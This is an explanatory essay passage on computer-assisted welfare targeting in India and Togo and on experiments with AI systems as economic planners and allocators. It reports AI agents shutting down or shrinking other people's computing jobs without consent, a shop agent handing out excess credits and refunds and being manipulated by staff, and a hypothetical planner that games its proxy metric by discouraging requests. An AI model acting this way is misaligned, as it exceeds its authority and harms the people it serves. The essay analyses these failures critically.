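India's ration system covers far more people than the UK's liver list. Officials have to decide whether hundreds of millions of people qualify for grain, and they increasingly leave much of the checking to computers.

### The right to grain and the fingerprint check

The National Food Security Act of 2013 covers up to 75% of India's rural population and 50% of its urban population, or about 813.5 million people. According to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025; a crore is 10 million), most of them are entitled to 5 kg of grain a month each. The poorest households get 35 kg a month whatever their size. The grain was heavily subsidized at first and is now free. State governments decide which households qualify and give them ration cards to use at some 551,000 licensed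 shops.

For decades, much of the grain never reached cardholders. A shopkeeper could record a sale to someone who had not come, then sell that grain at the market price. To prevent this, the government turned to Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The buyer touches a scanner, the machine checks the print against a central database, and the shopkeeper hands over the grain. By late 2025, shops distributed 98.75% of the grain using digital checks of this kind, according to ETV Bharat.

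The fingerprint check fails when a server is down, the shop has no signal or the scanner cannot read a print. A laborer with worn fingertips may fail every time. If failures were random, trying again would solve most of them, since at a 10% failure rate only one buyer in a thousand would fail three times in a row. A parliamentary committee found repeated failures among old people and manual workers, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* of July 2026.

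### What the Jharkhand trial found

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the fingerprint check in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. In an experiment covering 15 million people, the state brought in the new machines earlier in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts than in 45 others. Surveyors compared the grain the government sent out with the grain households received.

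On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage, the grain that disappeared on the way. It meant the average family spent slightly more time and travel buying grain. Families that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card beforehand received 10% less than similar families elsewhere.

A fingerprint scan confirms who came to the shop but not how much grain they took home. A shopkeeper can scan a buyer's finger, record 25 kg and hand over only 22 kg.

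The state later began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 kg a month and records sales of 900 kg. After ten months it should have 1,000 kg in stock, which is more than the next month's sales, so the state sends nothing. If the shopkeeper has already sold the surplus illegally, the shop is empty and families go without grain because of the shopkeeper's theft, even though the formula is correct.

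Leakage fell sharply after this change, but families also received less. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their grain at some point during the reforms. They attribute this mainly to how the state managed the transition, so a slower one might have kept more of the gain with less harm. For example, the state could have written off the grain that was already missing and counted only from then on.

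In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Jean Drèze and other critics complained that public summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had proved the fingerprint check reduced leakage. They are right that the experiment did not show this. Leakage fell with the later change, and the evidence for that is a comparison over time, which is weaker than a randomized trial.

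### Telangana and the wrong Syed Ali

Fingerprints only confirm that a buyer is the person on the card. To find cardholders who are too well off to qualify, governments compare the ration list with other records, such as tax returns and car registrations.

The southern Indian state of Telangana has used Samagra Vedika, a system that police first used to identify criminals, to help decide who qualifies for rations. It combines a person's records from many government databases into one profile. The databases don't always share an identity number, so the software has to estimate whether similar names belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) warned of the consequences for people's rights to social security and privacy after reports that the system had wrongly listed people as owning assets such as cars.

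One of those people was Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a local business. The software wrongly matched her late husband, the rickshaw puller Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, the Pulitzer Center reports. Officials could overrule the software's decisions only if they gave reasons and evidence. Accepting a decision required no explanation, so busy officials were likely to do so.

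Telangana canceled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. By 2022 the number of canceled cards was about 2.1 million, and that year the Supreme Court ordered the state to check them in the field and deal quickly with complaints, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* (a lakh is 100,000).

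More than 15,000 people were found to have been wrongly denied food, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. The true number is probably higher, because such errors are discovered only if somebody checks. Officials accepted that they had the wrong Syed Ali but then refused Bee for another reason. She had waited more than seven years for her grain. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that in January 2024 the state was using the same system to screen applications for new cards.

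Bee's legal right to grain never changed, and the shop still had grain. But the shopkeeper could only serve people on the list, so in practice her entitlement, in Sen's sense, depended on her record in the database. When that record changed, she lost her claim on food, like a Bengal laborer whose wage no longer bought rice.

India had about 203 million ration cards in December 2025. Software that wrongly matched 2% of them would cut off about 4 million families from their rations, while a planner looking at average accuracy would see 98%.

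### Card deletions in 2025 and 2026

Indian states deleted 24.9 million ration cards between 2020 and early December 2025, including 4.1 million in 2025, according to Outlook India. A parliamentary committee counted 68 million deletions from 2013 to 2025. Officials usually cited duplicate cards, deaths, migration, ineligibility and mismatches in e-KYC, an electronic check of each person's identity against Aadhaar.

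Many of the deletions were surely right. In a November 2026 survey by the food ministry, 13.2% of households receiving free grain did not meet the criteria, and the share reached about 40% in the worst states, according to Prabhasakshi's *PMGKAY* (2026). Since the law caps the number of people covered, a family that no longer qualifies can take the place of one that does. But about 7.9 million places were unfilled nationally in July 2026, so the cap alone could not explain why poor families were missing from the list.

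The central government runs a "Rightful Targeting Dashboard," which compares databases and flags suspicious cases for the states. It flagged 85.1 million people, and by December 2025 the states had removed 21.2 million of them, according to Free Press Journal's *States Eliminate 2.12 Crore Fake PDS Beneficiaries After Centre’s Data Audit* (2025). Some of the other 64 million may not have been checked yet. But if the states had removed everyone flagged without checking, they would have removed four people for each one they had found reason to remove by then.

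Tax data can be much more reliable than matching by name. In July 2026 Delhi canceled 179,825 ration cards covering 745,107 people. About 144,000 of the cards belonged to households with a member whose yearly income exceeded 600,000 rupees in the tax authority's records, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026). Delhi raised the income limit from 120,000 to 250,000 rupees that month. These households were far above both limits, so a small error in the data would not have changed their eligibility.

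An income limit set too low does more damage than a mistaken record match, because it applies to everyone. In Maharashtra, a city household must earn no more than 59,000 rupees a year to get the ordinary ration card, so a family earning 5,000 rupees a month, or 60,000 a year, doesn't qualify. Sameet Panda, a right-to-food campaigner, told Outlook India that many cancellations were based on limits from 2013 and 2014. If prices rose by 5% a year, a limit of 59,000 rupees would have to rise to about 106,000 after 12 years to keep the same buying power. Software that applies the old limit more strictly removes more poor people each year, even if it makes no errors.

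In September 2026 India's central government decided to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). The rule covers people who have bought no rations for six months in a row. Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* reports that officials want to find people who hold a card only to get other benefits, such as health insurance.

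A family may stop collecting grain because it doesn't need it, because it has moved away for work, or because the scanner rejects a grandmother's fingerprints. The sales records look the same in each case. Officials could separate some of these cases by counting failed scans as attempts to buy, which would take very little computing.

In May 2026 India's government approved a five-year program worth 255 billion rupees that includes NIRMAL, an AI-driven registry of beneficiaries linked to other ministries' data, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet briefing* (2026). In April, The Patriot's *45,000 ration cards scrapped in Delhi in over a year* (2026) reported that Delhi said it was not yet using AI to find ineligible cardholders but planned to. Better matching software would probably have told the two Syed Alis apart, but it would not raise Maharashtra's income limit.

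### Togo: predicting poverty from phone records

Unlike India, Togo had no list of poor households in 2020. When many people lost their income because of COVID-19 restrictions, the government started a cash program called Novissi within weeks. People applied by dialing a short code on any mobile phone and received the money in their mobile accounts. The first payments, about $20 a month, went mostly to informal workers around the capital, Lomé. The government selected them by the occupation they had given when registering to vote.

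That rule worked badly in the countryside, where most people farm. To expand into rural areas, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a group of researchers. Aiken, Bellue, Karlan and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

They first used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative districts. They then phoned thousands of people and asked questions to estimate each person's daily consumption. With the respondents' consent, they matched the answers to the phone company's records, such as how often people called, how many contacts they had and how they used mobile money. A machine-learning model learned which patterns went with poverty and estimated the consumption of everyone else with a phone. People in the chosen cantons with an estimate below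 $1.25 a day could get the cash.

Such programs are usually judged by their exclusion error, the share of people who should get aid and don't. The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic rules the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. It increased them by 9% to 35% compared with methods that would have needed a full registry of households. Togo had no such registry and could hardly have sent surveyors to every home during a pandemic. The phone model was therefore the better choice in the autumn of 2020, but its results are a poor reason not to build a registry.

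The accuracy figures also leave out some of the people who did not receive aid. Nobody could apply without a voter card and access to a phone, and the very poorest are the least likely to have either.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), by Aiken and other researchers, compared three ways of finding poor households in Bangladesh. A short survey of household characteristics was more accurate than phone data or nominations by neighbors, but phone data was the most cost-effective for national programs that must screen very large numbers of people.

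The same approach failed to measure changes in people's welfare. Part of Novissi was a randomized trial, and surveys found that the cash improved food security and mental health. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), Aiken and colleagues could not detect the effect from phone records alone. Phone data may distinguish poorer people from richer ones without showing whether a person's circumstances have recently changed. An automated system that relied on phone data could therefore be slow to identify a family that had just fallen into need.

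### Changing behavior to qualify

People can also manipulate their phone records once they know that aid depends on them. If the model treats people who make few calls as poor, anyone can appear poor by making fewer calls or buying a second SIM card. Togo's program was new and its model used earlier records, so applicants had no time to learn the rules. A permanent program would not have that protection.

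For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid people in Kenya according to how an algorithm scored their phone use, and people changed their phone use to get better scores. The researchers then measured how hard each habit was to change and built a formula that relied more on habits that were hard to fake. When people knew the rules, this formula did better than a standard model. It is somewhat less accurate at the start, because the most informative habits may also be the easiest to change.

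Officials can cheat too. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who got social benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that the number of households scoring just below the cutoff jumped sharply at about the time local officials learned the formula. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

People seem more willing to lie about what they own than to go without it. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. In randomly chosen Indonesian provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions to its census of household assets. Six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions, but sales had not fallen.

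Cardholders in India who want only the health insurance can easily satisfy the six-month rule by buying one month's grain twice a year. The rule will mostly affect people who don't know about it or can't get to the shop.

### Better prediction or a bigger budget

In a hypothetical program, 200 of 1,000 households are in need, and the budget covers 100. With perfect prediction, aid reaches 100 households in need. If 70% of the households a model picks are in need, aid reaches 70. With the same accuracy and a budget that covers 150 households, aid reaches 105 households in need, more than with perfect prediction and the smaller budget.

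Accuracy usually falls as the list gets longer, because the model picks the clearest cases first. To match the perfect prediction, at least 30 of the extra 50 payments (60%) have to reach households in need. The planner also has to compare the cost of 50 more payments with the cost of a better model.

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) generalizes this comparison by dividing the benefit of a small increase in capacity by the benefit of a small improvement in prediction. If the ratio is 4, the money should go to capacity when the two changes cost the same, but to prediction when better prediction costs a tenth as much.

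In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study how much improving predictions helps to find the people who are worst off. They measure a model by R², the share of the differences in people's need that it explains. A model with an R² of 0% does no better than guessing, and one with an R² of 100% predicts need perfectly. Improving predictions is most valuable when the model explains almost none or almost all of those differences.

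To see why, suppose need follows a bell curve and the budget now covers 200 households, which is also the number in need. The table shows how many more households in need the program reaches if R² rises by one percentage point, and how many extra places would produce the same gain.

| R² before the improvement | Extra households in need reached | Extra places with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 16 |
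| 25% | 1.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 4 |
| 98% | 4.7 | 11 |

Improving a model helps most when it is very inaccurate, since even a crude model is much better than guessing, or when it is nearly perfect, since few mistakes remain and further improvement can fix most of them. Poverty models usually fall in between, where one more point of R² is worth only three or four extra places in the program. The improvement is still worthwhile if it costs less than three or four payments, which is quite possible for software that serves millions of people.

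In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compared using predictions to choose which individuals to help with helping everyone in the neediest places. Using predictions about individuals worked better only if the places were similar to one another and the budget was large.

For example, the 1,000 households might live in 20 villages of 50. If two villages have 40 households in need each, paying everyone in those two uses the budget of 100 and reaches 80 households in need, compared with 70 using the model. If every village has 10 households in need, paying everyone in two villages reaches only 20.

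The size of the budget matters because only a few villages have many households in need. Suppose the budget doubles to 200 and the other 120 households in need are spread over the remaining 18 villages. Paying everyone in two more villages would reach about 13 more of them, for a total of 93. At the same accuracy, the model would reach 140, and it would do better than choosing whole villages unless its accuracy fell below 47%. Togo combined the two methods by choosing poor cantons first and then using the phone model to choose people within them, since average incomes cannot distinguish between people in the same canton.

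The formulas behind these results assign the same loss to a household that the program never reached and one that it cut off. But a family that has planned its spending around 20 kg of free grain a month is worse off when the grain stops than one that never had it, at least until it adjusts. A planner therefore has reason to demand stronger evidence for removing a family than for refusing one.

### Correcting a record and contesting a prediction

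A dashboard flags people for India's states to check, and on paper the procedure is better than Telangana's was. An official is supposed to visit before the state removes anyone, "so that genuine beneficiaries are not deleted," according to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution's *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (2025). The visit makes the state, which has the staff and the records, responsible for resolving a doubtful match.

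The rule for inactive cards reverses this order. The card stops working first, and the family then has three months to prove its identity and have the card restored. A family of four that takes the full three months loses 60 kg of grain. In Punjab alone, about 2.1 million of 15.2 million beneficiaries had not completed the electronic identity check by December 2025.

Even people who complete the check can lose their grain. Sakina Begum, a 32-year-old in Mumbai who earns about 5,000 rupees a month selling plastic cutlery, went to her ration shop three times before the server worked. She completed the check in July 2025 but then received nothing. The shopkeeper told her that her card had been canceled and that he didn't know why.

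The central government knows little about how often this happens. It told parliament in December 2025 that it had received no complaints of wrongful deletion, and the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution said in another answer that it had no data on cards canceled because of the electronic check. The lack of complaints to the central government is weak evidence that few deletions were wrong, because the people affected would complain to a shopkeeper or a state office. The parliamentary committee looked at the states and found complaints still unanswered.

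Panda wants the government to publish the list of canceled cards with the reasons and let cardholders contest them. That would have helped Bee, who could have shown within a day that her husband drove a rickshaw. The new AI program includes ASHA, a service for taking complaints in many languages by phone, WhatsApp and chatbot, with up to 300,000 exchanges a day. It could remove one obstacle for people who can't read or can't reach an office, but getting their grain back will depend on how quickly an official who can restore their card acts on the complaint.

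In Togo an appeal would have been harder to win. Bee could point to a false fact in her record, but a Togolese farmer wrongly rejected by the model would have had to show that it drew the wrong conclusion from accurate phone records. Proving that would have required a home visit to measure how the household lived. The program used phone data because it could not visit everyone, but visiting only the people who appeal would be much cheaper. If 1,000 people applied and the model rejected 600, of whom 60 appealed, surveyors would visit 60 homes instead of 1,000.

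If the formula were published, people could check their own scores, as Sarah Meredith did with the liver calculator, but applicants would also learn which phone habits to change. A planner can avoid most of this conflict by publishing rules based on facts that are hard to fake, such as land ownership or a government salary. The phone model can be kept for emergencies, when the alternative is to pay nobody for months.

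## AI systems as planners: simulations, trials and alignment failures

In India and Togo, computers applied rules that officials and researchers had chosen. AI systems have also set the rules themselves or handed out goods case by case, mostly in simulations and small trials.

### Learned taxes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated economy in which four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Another program, the planner, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents and the planner learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating the ones that raise their scores. An agent's score rises with after-tax income and falls with work. The planner's score is either productivity multiplied by equality, or the agents' total satisfaction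 with more weight on low earners.

The agents' best behavior changes whenever the taxes do, which makes the learning unstable, so the researchers had the agents practice under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

In a simple economy where each agent makes one decision, the learned taxes matched the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the four-agent economy, they beat the formula by 12% on productivity times equality and by 8% on weighted satisfaction. With ten agents the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a skilled builder who faced a higher tax bought less wood and stone, so the poorer agents who gathered them earned less.

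The agents also learned to avoid taxes by concentrating their income in some years. This worked because the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates above them. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total, but one that earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other pays 80. The learned taxes still performed better than the alternatives, because the planner had trained against agents that did this.

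Zheng and colleagues warn that the results are not ready for use in real policy. The agents cannot emigrate, hide income or vote, and their tastes follow a fixed formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the planner's objective. The project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that a learned policy also worked with human participants, an encouraging result but one limited to the same small game.

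### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let people judge the result instead of choosing an objective for them. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, players put some of their coins into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. One player got 10 coins a round, and the other three got the same or fewer.

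Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and three poorer players each contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and three familiar rules divide it very differently.

| Rule | Returned to the richer player | Returned to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

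Under the last rule, the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. A rule that is too generous to the poorer players can therefore shrink the fund they depend on.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained a planner to find a rule that would win the networks' votes. New groups of people played under the learned rule and one of the other three rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. It resembled the third rule, but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When inequality was greatest, it had no clear advantage over the third rule.

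The planner's results depended heavily on how its training simulated people. A second version was trained with simulated players who maximized their own earnings. It paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who form a majority, and the richer player soon stopped contributing. In a comparison of the two versions, 57% of people preferred the one trained on human behavior. The researchers also paid 61 experienced players to divide the fund by hand, and 63% of new players preferred the learned rule to these referees.

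Votes are a better objective than a formula the designers prefer, because the people affected cast them. They suit a game in which everyone can try both rules within minutes, but people cannot try two tax systems for a decade each before voting.

### Language models as allocators

The planners in those two studies were trained for a single task, whereas language models, the systems behind chatbots, carry over tendencies from their general training. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) made each of 20 language models the sole allocator of work among 12 smaller models of unequal ability. Receiving work represented welfare, as having a job does for a person. Each allocator's score was a measure of how evenly it distributed the number of tasks, multiplied by the output obtained for a given cost.

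The best of the 20 models scored 30.1, below the 36.5 scored by a one-line rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest. Random assignment scored 27.6, better than 15 of the models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last with 18.0, though it was near the top of a popular chatbot ranking.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favor output over equality. Judging by their figures, the models also seem to have been bad at getting output. GPT-5 divided work half as equally as random assignment did and produced only 31% more for its cost, while a rule that always picked from the best performers produced more than three times as much as random assignment. The test may have handicapped the models by showing them only the last three rounds, and newer models might do better. A more lasting worry is that the models' priorities were easy to change. Limits on answer length pushed them toward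 output. Threats and temptations in the instructions pushed them toward equality, and a planner that responds to threats would reward people for making them.

Models also do not reliably share people's sense of a fair share. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) showed models the same divisions of treasure that 150 people had judged, and asked whether the share they would receive was acceptable. The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of the main models tested, agreed 61% of the time, less than a much smaller model. People disagree with one another too, so no model could reach 100%. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, so the models were least reliable in the disputed cases where a planner would most need guidance. However, the models were judging their own shares, and might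 judge differently when dividing goods among others.

### AI shopkeepers and bargaining agents

Companies have also let language models handle real money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes below cost. The weeks with losses largely disappeared with newer models, better tools and an instruction to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop also expanded to New York and London. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, later opened a store in San Francisco where an AI agent hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay.

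Competition is harder for language models. *Market-Bench* (2026) put 20 of them in charge of rival shops in a simulation. A few steadily increased their capital, while many roughly broke even.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market instead of a shop. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents negotiated without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the employees then honored. Software agents can therefore collect some of the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought a planner could not get, at least when people are willing to talk for ten minutes. They can also miss relevant facts. One agent learned its owner's taste but not what he already owned, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he had.

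### Planner against market in simulation

Fernández Salguero, whose tests of balancing and false reports are covered in the discussion of Soviet planning, also compared a planner with a market in the same artificial economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner uses demand figures with an average error of about 3%, calculates the output required from every sector, and gives priority to essential goods. The market has 140 firms, which adjust output to prices over ten rounds. An enhanced version of the market has smoother prices and larger reserves.

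A scoring program then adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption, pollution and violations of rights, so lower scores are better. It repeats the sum with 25 sets of weights because people disagree about which losses matter most.

| Test | Planner | Market | Enhanced market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 10 initial economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, 5 further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
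| Average loss, 100 extra economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel shortage | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner performed best in every economy and under every set of weights. A search for disruptions that would change this result found none, though with scarce capacity and one set of weights, the planner's loss came within 5% of the enhanced market's.

Fernández Salguero warns that the design favors the planner. The program assigns the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, which leaves about 59 sectors without a firm on average. The economy he checked had 61 empty sectors, or 40.7%. Firms cannot move into an empty sector even if its price rises, while the planner sets output for every sector. Simulating more economies cannot correct this, because each one has the same fault.

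The scoring also favors the planner. Its rights violations are fixed at zero, whatever the disruption. Where capacity allows, it raises the supply of essential goods toward 94% of demand, which is almost exactly what the scoring program checks. The market has no comparable rationing or emergency purchases. The score compares a sector's total output with what final users want and ignores what other industries need. In the Soviet example, final users wanted 40 tons of coal and the steelworks needed another 60. If the mines produced only 40 tons, this score would show no shortage.

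A fair comparison would make both the planner and the market buy or allocate real inputs, let firms enter empty sectors, and count abuses from what each side did. As it stands, the benchmark shows that a planner with good data and a rule protecting essentials outperforms a market in which two fifths of the industries are missing. The benchmark is useful mainly as software that others can correct and rerun.

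### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides better evidence for centralization. It tested language models on 77 scenarios in which several people's requests compete for one resource. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, and the staff must rebook anyone they displace. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

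| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Code waiting for a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, a group order or booking, the shared agent honored one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

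Much of the loss came from ordinary coordination failures. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but often ordered before reading it. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba frequently shut down or shrank other people's computing jobs without asking. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, because the score counted the value of finished work but didn't account for whether anyone had agreed.

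Separate agents with a lead agent told to rank jobs by value beat the shared agent in teams of four and eight, but not sixteen. At the clinic, separate agents could catch up without a leader. Telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on what relatives reported and finish the booking before ending the call raised success from 71% to 95%.

The experiment is good evidence that someone should set common priorities. It is weaker evidence about markets, because the separate agents had no prices or budgets and could only talk. It also assumes that people describe their needs honestly. A researcher who learned that the shared agent ranks jobs by deadline could invent an earlier deadline, just as food bank B could claim that cereal was worth 6.

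When agents do bid, a market can outperform a central planner. *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a blog post by Strange Loop Canon, compared a strong model that split work among others with a market in which three models bid for each task. The market scored 7.2 out of 10 for $1.34, and the manager scored 6.7 for $5.33. The market gained most on hard reasoning problems, because another model could try after one failed. The test covered only 15 tasks and allocated work rather than goods, so it is weak evidence at most. Splitting a planner into many agents may also make its behavior less ethical. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks.

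### How a planner's objective fails

All of these planners optimized a proxy for something else. Suppose a city has 800 meals a day for 1,000 hungry people and uses an AI planner to minimize unfilled requests. At first everyone asks, and 200 requests go unfilled. The planner then moves requests to a phone app. The 300 people without smartphones stop asking, and the other 700 all get a meal. Unfilled requests drop to zero, but the number of people who go hungry rises from 200 to 300, and 100 meals are left over.

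Unfilled requests were a proxy, a measurable substitute for hunger, and stopped tracking it once the planner could change who asked. Something similar happened in Anthropic's shop, where the company appointed a second AI agent as manager to stop Claudius from giving away its profits. Discounts fell by about 80%, but store credits doubled and refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it, tripled. The company suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the failure came from an aim the models acquired in training, not from their instructions.

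People then adapt to the proxy. Once the 700 app users learn that the planner fills every request, 100 of them ask for a second meal. Requests now equal supply and the records look perfect, even though 300 people are still hungry. The simulated taxpayers similarly shifted their income between years, and phone users in Kenya changed their habits when a formula paid them to. Claudius was even easier to fool. During a vote on a name for the new manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company backed one suggestion. Claudius believed it and ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive.

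A planner can also change the preferences it measures. Suppose 480 of the 800 requests are for hot meals and 320 are for dry packs, but the kitchen can cook only 240 hot meals. After weeks of refusals, half of those who wanted hot food ask for packs instead. The planner can now meet every request, and it records that 70% of people prefer packs. A system rewarded for satisfying requests would gain as much by discouraging people as by cooking 240 more meals. Because discouraging them is cheaper, it might then recommend closing part of the kitchen.

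This step is the least tested of the four. The AI Economist could not show it because its agents' tastes never change, and ten rounds of an investment game leave little time for people's tastes to shift. Anthropic did notice that its staff had tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which helped the shop's results. A planner counting requests would have recorded lower demand for discounts, even though staff still preferred to pay less.

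Finally, a single planner's error affects everyone at once. Suppose each of ten cities has a 10% chance of ordering too little food in a given month. If their errors are independent, on average one city runs short each month, and the others can send it food. If all ten rely on the same forecast, the average is the same, but all the cities run short together in one month out of ten, and none has food to send.

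Experiments show that copies of the same model can make very similar mistakes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning about a road kept avoiding it even though it was the emptier one. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average times below 60 minutes, and no agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents left available capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste much more than giving all nine the same number. A central planner could avoid this crowding by assigning drivers to roads directly, but it would still send them the wrong way if the warning itself was false.

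### What human review catches and misses

People caught several of Claudius's errors because they knew something the models had overlooked. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and its AI manager were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered a staff member $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the shop. A colleague then mentioned that it had no authority to hire anyone. The AI manager was a poor check because it ran on the same underlying model and tended to miss the same things, so a second copy of a planner cannot replace an independent reviewer.

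These mistakes were visible in a single message, but reviewers do much worse when each decision looks reasonable and the fault appears only when the decisions are taken together. In two of the four parallel markets in Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model as their agent. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and, as a buyer, paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one market and the weaker one in another, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one.

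Checking a random sample of decisions helps catch common errors but can miss rare ones. If a planner makes a million decisions a day and 2% are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 mistakes, enough to reveal a problem. A fault that affects one person in 10,000 harms 100 people a day, but the same sample has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Those people need to know that something went wrong and be able to complain.

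Anthropic could measure the price gap because it had run the same market four times with different agents. An auditor could test a planner the same way, by replaying a day's requests through a different system and comparing who got what. Paliskara and colleagues found that a simple automatic check also helped in the group orders. They repeated runs in which Claude Opus 5 had ignored the special request. The agent honored the request in 46% of repeats with no change, and in 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

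## Proposals for an AI-planned economy, and the replies

Nobody has put an AI system in charge of a whole economy, but since 2023 writers have argued about whether anyone should. The debate intensified in August 2026, when Martin Sandbu, the *Financial Times*'s European economics commentator, sided with those who favor planning.

### What each proposal would centralize

Sandbu argues in the *Financial Times* that AI overturns the assumptions of the old calculation debate and makes a socialist economy possible, according to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), a notice from a network that promotes democratic planning. The economist Craig Pirrong quotes more of the article in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a hostile reply on his blog, Streetwise Professor. Lange wanted a computer to find the prices a market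 would have found, while Sandbu hopes that AI can go beyond prices and predict who wants or needs each thing, and who can make it at what cost. The planner would then both collect this information and decide who gets what.

Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, describe what an AI planner would need, though they expect it to fail. It would have to estimate the state of the economy, including things that nobody measures directly, such as public support for the government. Politicians would give it an objective. It would also need the state's power to set prices, direct materials, and create, merge or close companies. They would let it make only small changes at a time, because it could not reliably predict what other countries would do. In their adaptation of the Turing test, an AI planner succeeds if nobody can tell its results from a market's. Since no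 market would be left for comparison, they would instead judge it by whether people cooperate willingly and feel no more coerced than before.

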